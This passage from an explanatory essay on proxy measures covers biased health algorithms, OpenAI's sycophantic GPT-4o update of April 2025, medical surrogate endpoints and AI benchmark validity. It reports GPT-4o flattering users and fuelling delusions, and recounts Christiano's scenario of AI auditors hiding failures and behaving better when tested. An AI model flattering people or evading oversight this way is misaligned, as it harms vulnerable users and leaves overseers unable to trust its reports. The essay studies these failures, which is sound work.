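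A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, because it misses undiagnosed conditions in patients doctors never see. The study did not test health systems' assumption that the sickest patients will benefit most from the program. Because the hospital used the scores to decide who got extra care, that care might have improved the health of high-scoring patients and distorted the comparison. The researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

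The gap between cost and need existed from the start, so the score would have failed even if nobody had gamed it. A health system with linked records could probably have found the gap before using the score to make decisions.

### Judging a proxy by a close relative

An outcome check adds little if it repeats the proxy's errors. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect racial and gender bias. If a company tests such an algorithm against the same supervisors' ratings a year later, the test will count the bias as accuracy. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit measures a surrogate endpoint again.

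In the earlier model, the proxy is the target plus an independent error, and the target and the error each have variance 1. Suppose the check is also the target plus an error of the same size, and the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The correlation between the proxy and the check is then (1 + *ρ*)/2. This is 0.5 if the errors are unrelated and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8. The increase makes the check look more reassuring, but it comes entirely from the correlated errors, and neither measure tracks the target any better.

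The Claude study found such an overlap in a preference model, a kind of reward model. The model shared users' bias toward potentially harmful conversations, so a developer could not rely on it to catch problems that thumbs-up ratings had not revealed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

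OpenAI trained its updates with reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes to incorporate memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

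Before the launch, the model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs ratings had also been used to train the model. None of the deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

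Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although its test results were good. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users who had tried the model had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that AI researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to think they cover everything important.

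The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account on May 2, it promised to:

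- treat problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even if A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add tests for sycophancy and improve its other tests
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

Measuring long-term satisfaction would reveal some regrets that an instant rating misses. But it still relies on the user's own judgment, and someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a delusion may remain satisfied for months.

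### What the quick reversal left in place

OpenAI could act within days because users noticed the flattery immediately and complained publicly, and because it still had the previous version. Slower harms did not produce such a clear signal. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

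OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had records of slower harms but did not know their scale. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We cannot tell from these cases how many crises the chatbot caused, or which version was responsible. In August, more than three months after the rollback, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

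The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was before launch. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem. Four employees also said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version. If the reporters are right, OpenAI had fairly specific evidence before launch and gave it less weight than the metrics.

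The episode doesn't prove that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than metrics. It became famous because the testers were right, and companies rarely publish accounts of models that felt slightly off to testers and then did well. It also doesn't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves, since OpenAI blames a combination of changes.

### When checking also depends on what is easy to measure

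People noticed the problem with GPT-4o even though the company's metrics had not shown it. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that people could gradually lose the ability to notice such problems as they rely more on AI.

The argument is that trial and error needs a quick way to measure success. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Bob can't use this method to work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because he can't measure that quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favors goals that are easy to measure. Police forces, for example, might use it to reduce complaints and make citizens report feeling safer, and might eventually do this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

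For a while, people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. As the world became more complex, this work would become too difficult for people to do without AI. They would have to choose and improve the AI systems by trial and error, which again requires something measurable. If officials chose an automated police auditor by how convincing they found its reports, they might end up with one that writes convincing reports but misses hidden complaints. An auditor for the auditor would have the same weakness. Christiano thinks people may never broadly agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

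The strongest reply came from the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* that this halfway condition would be unstable. If AI systems were fairly well aligned with what people want, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned systems and to reverse earlier damage, such as manipulation by algorithms that maximize clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. A long, unnoticed decline would be unlikely in either case.

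Christiano had already accepted in the same discussion that the period might be short, but he considered it important because it was the last time people could change course. He expected people to avoid catastrophe more often than not. If they failed, he thought, videos of what AI systems were doing might still look acceptable to human raters after things had gone badly wrong.

Shulman's reply is most convincing where people can verify the help they get from AI. An auditor that finds a hidden complaint can show it to people, and checking that it is real is much easier than finding it. A report that there are no hidden complaints is harder to verify, especially if the auditor can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. Noticing a failure may therefore depend on keeping some checks that nobody uses for training or selection. OpenAI's testers provided such a check, although the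 company overruled them. If it began choosing testers whose impressions best predicted A/B results, it would end up with testers who liked whatever users liked.

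## How medicine tests a proxy against outcomes

The most developed methods for checking a proxy come from medical trials, where the target can be as definite as whether a patient is still alive. Counting deaths takes many patients and a long time, so trials often measure a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint, instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 17 and 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and on what counts as a surrogate. Some drugs reach US patients on surrogate evidence through the accelerated approval pathway. Trials that use surrogates tend to be small and short, so they can miss harms as well as overstate benefits.

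### The drugs that suppressed irregular beats

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early. Survivors with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists believed that suppressing the beats would prevent some of these deaths, and two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well.

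Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the dispute over whether trials for approval had to count deaths or could count suppressed beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies organized a conference on the question. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, and by Holman's account he cut off critical discussion several times. The FDA accepted suppression as an endpoint, although several of its members acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Leefmann assumes that Holman's version is correct without checking it independently.

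By April 1989, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely to suppress premature beats that seemed harmless.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested the belief directly. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the study drugs on each patient. Only patients whose premature beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned that drug or a placebo. This gave the drugs about as favorable a test as they could have had, because everyone in the comparison had already responded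 well on the surrogate. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, or 75 percent, had passed the first stage by the end of March 1989.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide that April. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The abstract reproduced in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to arrhythmia, so the drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent.

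Doctors could hardly have noticed this from their own patients. A doctor who treated 50 such people for ten months would expect about four deaths with the drugs and about two without them, and heart attack survivors die often enough that two extra deaths would not look strange. Less serious problems gave no warning either, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common with and without the drugs. The companies had data on more than 3,000 patients, but according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, those data had given no sign of so serious an effect. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, because they would not have shown how similar patients fared without the drugs.

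### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that really does predict the outcome, and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a drug cuts the share of patients with arrhythmia from 40 to 10 percent. Without the drug, the risk of death is 6 percent for patients with arrhythmia and 2 percent for the rest. The drug also has a toxic effect that adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk. (The figures are invented.)

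| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with arrhythmia | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of death with arrhythmia | 6% | 10% |
| Risk of death without arrhythmia | 2% | 6% |
| Deaths among all patients | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The last row is a weighted average: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 without the drug, and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 with it. Arrhythmia predicts a death rate 4 points higher in both groups. A researcher who looked at either group alone would conclude that arrhythmia was a good surrogate.

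Evidence that arrhythmia itself kills people would not have solved the problem. If arrhythmia does kill, the drug spares 30 percent of patients a 4-point risk of death, which lowers the overall death rate by 1.2 points. The toxic effect then adds 4 points, for a net increase of 2.8. This case fits Chen and others' formal definition of the surrogate paradox, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) restates: the treatment has a positive average causal effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has one on the outcome, but the treatment's average causal effect on the outcome is negative.

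*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together rule the paradox out. With survival as the outcome and freedom from arrhythmia as the surrogate, patients who do better on the surrogate must be at least as likely to survive, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and it must not reduce survival among patients with the same surrogate value. This drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it raises the risk of death among arrhythmia-free patients from 2 to 6 percent. Researchers cannot check the third condition in a trial that doesn't count deaths.

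The paradox can also arise without a toxic side effect, when a treatment improves the surrogate in some people and worsens the outcome in others. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a subscription service whose new feature appeals to customers who were going to stay anyway. Suppose 900 of these customers watch ten more minutes a day, while 100 wavering customers watch five minutes less and 20 of those cancel. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes, but the service loses 2 percent of its customers.

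### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. His idea was that if a trial finds no difference between treatments on the surrogate, this should be a valid test of whether they differ on the real outcome. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list the four criteria that researchers use to check this:

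1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate affects the outcome.
4. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

The fourth does most of the work. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *Y* for the outcome. The criterion is then

P(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict their outcome. This condition does not hold for the drug in the table, because a patient without arrhythmia has a 2 percent risk if untreated and a 6 percent risk if given the drug.

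Few surrogates pass, because most treatments affect a person in several ways and a single measurement seldom captures them all. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that strong conditions of this kind "almost always fail in practice". Passing is also hard to establish, because researchers have to show that no effect remains after they account for the surrogate, and a small trial may fail to detect one that does. The second criterion also requires a trial large and long enough to show an effect on the outcome itself. Researchers who have run such a trial no longer need the surrogate for that treatment, so validating it helps only with later treatments.

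Randomization doesn't fully protect the test either. Suppose scarred heart muscle raises the risk of death, and arrhythmia is only a sign of the scarring. Of 100 patients, 40 have scars, arrhythmia and a 6 percent risk of death, and the other 60 have neither condition and a 2 percent risk. A drug stops the arrhythmia in 30 of the 40 and does nothing else, so 3.6 percent of patients die with or without it. Among patients without arrhythmia, however, the risk is 2 percent on placebo and 3.3 percent on the drug, because that group now includes 30 people with scars. The criterion correctly rejects arrhythmia as a surrogate, but a researcher could easily mistake the difference for a toxic effect of the drug. Such confounding can also hide a real toxic effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that a surrogate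 can pass tests of this kind and still be subject to the paradox.

### Comparing patients who would respond alike

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this confounding, called *principal stratification*. It groups patients by what their surrogate would be under each treatment, rather than by its observed value. Let *S*(0) and *Y*(0) be a patient's surrogate and outcome without the drug, and *S*(1) and *Y*(1) the same patient's surrogate and outcome with it. A surrogate is a *principal surrogate* if, among patients with *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s*, *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) have the same distribution for every value of *s*. This means that among patients whose surrogate the drug doesn't change, it must not change the distribution of outcomes either.

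If the toxic drug in the table never causes arrhythmia, 60 percent of patients would be free of arrhythmia with or without the drug, 10 percent would have it either way, and the drug would suppress it in the remaining 30 percent. In the first group, the drug does not affect arrhythmia but raises the risk of death from 2 to 6 percent, so arrhythmia is not a principal surrogate for this drug.

In the example of the harmless drug and the scarred hearts, arrhythmia qualifies because the drug changes nobody's risk, but suppressing the arrhythmia saves no one. The definition protects against effects that bypass the surrogate, but it doesn't guarantee that improving the surrogate improves the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin therefore also required that the surrogate predict the outcome well in future studies that measure only the surrogate.

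The greater obstacle is that no patient can take both the drug and the placebo at once. If a patient on the drug has no arrhythmia, we can't tell whether the drug suppressed it or the patient would never have had it. Weir and Taylor (2022) describe this as a continuing difficulty in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates. Researchers have to rely on further assumptions to deal with it.

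### Looking across many trials

Another approach is to compare randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. This avoids the question of what happens inside each patient.

For each trial *i*, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α<sub>*i*</sub>, and on the outcome, β<sub>*i*</sub>. They then plot β against α, with one point for each trial. *R*²<sub>trial</sub> is the share of the variation in β that the surrogate effects explain. *R*²<sub>indiv</sub> measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are correlated in individual patients, and it can be high even when *R*²<sub>trial</sub> is close to zero. For example, heart attack survivors with fewer premature beats may live longer, even if drugs that suppress more beats save no more lives.

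Suppose that in past trials, drugs of one type lowered a blood marker by 10 points on average and saved 10 lives per 1,000 patients. From trial to trial, the two effects have standard deviations of 5 points and 10 lives, and a correlation of 0.8, so *R*²<sub>trial</sub> is 0.64. If the effects are jointly normal, a new drug that lowers the marker by *s* points should save

10 + 1.6(*s* − 10)

lives per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 6. A drug that lowers the marker by 10 points then has about a 5 percent chance of costing lives overall. If it lowers the marker by only 5 points, the chance is 37 percent.

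The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers count on a benefit. If they accept a 2.5 percent chance of harm, the threshold here is about 11 points, slightly more than the average past drug achieved. This calculation assumes that the past averages and the new drug's effect on the surrogate are known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in them would usually raise the threshold.

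A strong correlation across trials is therefore not enough by itself. If the past drugs had saved no lives on average, and everything else were the same, a new drug with a typical effect on the marker would be as likely to do harm as good. Conversely, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues say that even a weak correlation may carry little risk of the paradox if the treatments have large benefits on both measures. Some agencies that decide which treatments to pay for, including one in Germany, use fixed cut-offs to judge surrogates, but Weir and Taylor think the context must matter too.

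Researchers can check such predictions on trials whose results they already have. Bujkiewicz and colleagues hide the treatment's effect on the final outcome in one trial, predict it from the surrogate and the other trials, and see whether the real result falls within the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial. They applied the method to multiple sclerosis, where relapses and visible brain lesions may serve as early signs of worsening disability.

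VanderWeele, who catalogued the causes of the surrogate paradox, considered comparison across trials the most effective way to assess its risk. The main drawback is that many trials must already have followed patients long enough to observe the outcomes. Manyara and colleagues therefore urge researchers to record deaths or other target outcomes even in surrogate trials too small to give a clear answer, because the data can help validate the surrogate later. The comparison is also not randomized. Trials differ in their patients, doses and lengths of follow-up, and any of these differences might explain why some showed larger effects on both the surrogate and the target outcome.

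### Combining early measures into an index

Outside medicine, researchers rarely have dozens of trials that measured both an early result and a late one. Economists may have a single experiment that measured only early results, plus ordinary records that cover other people for years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to combine the experiment with the records.

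Take an experiment that puts some pupils in smaller classes. It measures their mathematics and reading scores, but the researchers want to know about graduation. They first use the older records to predict graduation from the two scores. Then they apply this prediction to every pupil in the experiment and compare the average for small classes with the average for ordinary ones. The predicted value is the *surrogate index*:

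μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

where *S* now stands for all the early measures together, *X* for the pupils' characteristics beforehand, and the expectation comes from the older records. If the prediction is linear, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point higher chance of graduating, and a point in reading with a 1-point higher chance. If small classes raise mathematics by 4 points and reading by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

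The method gives the right answer on average under three assumptions. The first is *unconfoundedness*, which means that treatment in the experiment must be as good as randomly assigned once we account for *X*. The second is *surrogacy*, which is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to the whole set of early measures. The third is *comparability*, which means that people with the same early results and characteristics must have the same distribution of later outcomes in the older records as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues remark that earlier work relied on comparability without stating it. They also prove that we cannot jointly test the assumptions with the data used for the index, because those data don't include both the treatment and the long-term outcome for anyone.

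Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. An education program may raise wages through mathematical, language and social skills, and an index that includes only mathematics will miss the effects of the other two. Using several measures can also make an index less likely to overrate a treatment. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. An index built on clicks alone will then overrate a clickbait advertisement, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error.

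Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. An experiment there had followed people for nine years and found that the program raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table shows what they would have estimated after different lengths of time.

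| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the average effect over nine years, while the average effect measured so far was nearly double that because the program's benefits later faded. However, the nine-year average includes those six quarters, so part of the outcome being predicted had already been observed. After two quarters, the index gave only about half the true effect, and nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year data.

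The researchers also used the hidden data to test the assumptions directly. With six quarters of early results, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but they rejected comparability. The estimate was still accurate. When they dropped only the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gave a range of −7.6 to 19.4 points. Most of the precision in the estimate of 6.1 points came from the assumptions.

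Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index more widely, on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics. It consistently underestimated positive long-term effects, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programs worked. The index can also overestimate effects. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that if earlier treatments in the historical data led to further ones, the index will include gains from those later treatments in its estimate and overstate what a new treatment achieves by itself.

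### Tests on past online experiments

Online companies can test surrogates far more often than doctors can, because they run thousands of experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 past Netflix experiments, which tested 1,098 variations on the company's personalization algorithms. They built an index from the first 14 days of a measure and compared its results with the measure's actual average over 63 days.

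The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95 percent of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect, and in which direction. Much of this agreement was on changes with no clear effect, because most changes had none at 63 days. Of the changes the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79 percent were significantly beneficial at 63 days and none were significantly harmful. The index identified 65 percent of all the changes that were significantly beneficial at 63 days.

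Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable if shorter tests let a company try more changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week experiments to make the same gains, while the shorter cycle could allow up to 300 percent more. The 63-day average again included the first 14 days, and a change that slowly drove customers away might still have looked good after two months.

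In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe what other companies had found, drawing on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft, for example, had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

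The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including the quality of content. Facebook once stopped using several quality signals, such as those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. A company that judged either change by its first month would have made the wrong choice for its long-term aims.

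The reassuring part of this evidence is incomplete. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually end an experiment early if the first results are very bad or very good, and run only a selected few for long. Companies therefore know less about how early losses develop than about how early gains do. The workshop participants also preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary records were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

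### From one treatment to the next

All of these methods use past treatments to predict the effects of a new one. They work only if the new treatment changes the surrogate and the outcome in much the same way as the old ones did. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index performs well only within one class of experiment, and that applying an index learned from notification experiments to a change in ranking could be very misleading.

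One participant described how a company can invalidate its own surrogate. Past experiments may show that changes which bring users back on day 7 also keep them active on day 60. The team might then start sending every user a notification every seven days. More people will come back on day 7, but the old experiments didn't include such notifications, so they provide no evidence about whether the notifications keep users active on day 60. This is the kind of causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it can happen even when a company has validated the surrogate with experiments.

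A proxy can mislead when it is used to compare drugs that work in different ways. Maloney observed that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, had improved survival in patients with irregular beats after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing those beats. If researchers had ranked drugs by how well they suppressed those beats, they might have preferred flecainide to a drug that saved lives. Beta blocker trials could not have revealed the danger of flecainide, because none of them tested a drug with its toxic effect.

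Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing treatments by mechanism and applying evidence from one experiment only to others that affect users through the same steps. That is sensible, but it requires knowing the mechanism, and the investigators in the heart trial still did not know why the drugs had killed people when they published their final results. When they stopped testing two of the drugs, they continued with a third, moricizine, because it had shown no significant excess of deaths. Moricizine also suppressed premature beats, but according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, its follow-up trial ended early because more patients were dying on it too.

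## Testing the measures used to judge and train AI systems

The heart trial could count deaths, but developers of AI systems often want to measure qualities that nobody can count, such as how well a model reasons or how safe it is. They write a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and name it after the quality. Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence and personality. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning evidence that it measures the abstract quality, or construct, it is named after.

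### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark has *content validity* if its tasks cover everything important in the construct it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. AIME's question setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so the benchmark leaves out large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models. A high score is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic in general.

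A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same construct. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and four whose answer format distorted the scores. Among the other 48, benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with one another, but benchmarks of bias, or of refusal to help with harmful requests, often had near-zero or negative correlations. A model can therefore look fair on one bias benchmark and prejudiced on another. Both benchmarks could still be well made, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated faults.

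A test has *discriminant validity* if it agrees less closely with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 stronger (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so some apparent progress on bias may be progress in reasoning.

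Measures of refusal did better on this kind of test. A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing nearly everything, so researchers also built over-refusal benchmarks, which penalize models for refusing harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. A developer who measured only refusals of harmful requests would miss this tradeoff.

*Predictive validity* means that scores predict a later result people care about. A test of reward models has it if the reward models that score higher produce better language models when used in training. Checking for predictive validity comes closest to checking outcomes directly, and it provides the evidence a developer most needs before using a measure to guide training.

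Two tests can also agree because they share a method. In 1959, Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring several traits with several methods and checking whether the results grouped by trait or by method. Desai and colleagues adapted this approach and found that benchmarks that used a language model as judge resembled one another. Sharing this kind of scoring predicted a high correlation much better than sharing a construct did. Agreement between two such benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that either measures what its name suggests.

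### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers provide evidence that their benchmarks are valid. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 specialists then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a list of questions about each.

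Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 percent of the papers, although the reviewers counted even a designer's argument that the tasks better captured what users want as evidence. Only 31.2 percent compared the results with a more realistic setting. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a lead of a point or two was due to chance.

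These percentages are less reliable than they look. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Still, it is very unlikely that different reviewers would have turned 16 percent into a majority.

A benchmark can also fail because its answer key is wrong. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physics faculty and graduate researchers check the questions, official solutions and model answers on six physics benchmarks. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong involved a faulty official solution, a grading mistake or an ambiguous question. After the experts corrected or removed the bad items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on one benchmark and from 61.0 to 87.2 percent on another. The corrected scores cover only the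 questions that the experts kept, so part of the rise may come from the change in questions. Still, the original scores would have badly misled anyone using them to decide whether AI could help with advanced physics. They were too low, whereas memorized answers had inflated the scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### One safety score for several behaviors

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages scores from five safety benchmarks, four of which include harmful requests that a model should decline. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the scores on these four could measure a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse such requests. On three of the four, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left little to analyze. The researchers therefore studied the fourth, HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 67 percent, using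 the results of 81 models on 398 of its items.

Their method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing. In its simplest useful form, the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If one trait drives the results, a single *θ* for each model should be enough to predict which items it passes. If several traits are involved, a model needs several values of *θ*.

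Stewart and colleagues fitted both versions to 80 percent of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one trait, which also allowed for lucky passes, had an average log-loss of 0.322. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so 0.322 corresponds to a typical probability of about 72 percent. A version with three traits gave each model separate abilities for direct harmful requests, requests placed in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It reached 0.258, or about 77 percent, and did better in all five repetitions.

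The copyright items differed most clearly from the others. Ability on them correlated at 0.45 with ability on direct requests, compared with 0.79 between direct requests and longer scenarios. This makes sense, because whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorized the lyric. Suppose two models are tested on 300 dangerous requests and 100 copyright requests. The first passes 270 of the dangerous requests and 30 of the copyright ones, while the second passes 210 and 90. Both score 75 percent overall, but the second complies with 90 dangerous requests and the first with only 30.

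Such mixing can distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated overall ability and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched models separately on each of the three abilities, only one item remained. Some apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from combining different behaviors into one score. But they matched models using the same items they were testing, which could also have hidden real differences. The sample included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and two language models judged all the answers.

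The audit undermines the claim that a higher total score on HarmBench means a stronger tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is probably how most people read the total. Developers can still learn from the separate scores, and the average may be enough for someone who wants a rough overall grade.

### What rankings can still establish

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), by Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, lists many criticisms of benchmarks, including Goodhart's law and poor transfer from benchmarks to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt thinks there is a reason they have driven progress despite these problems.

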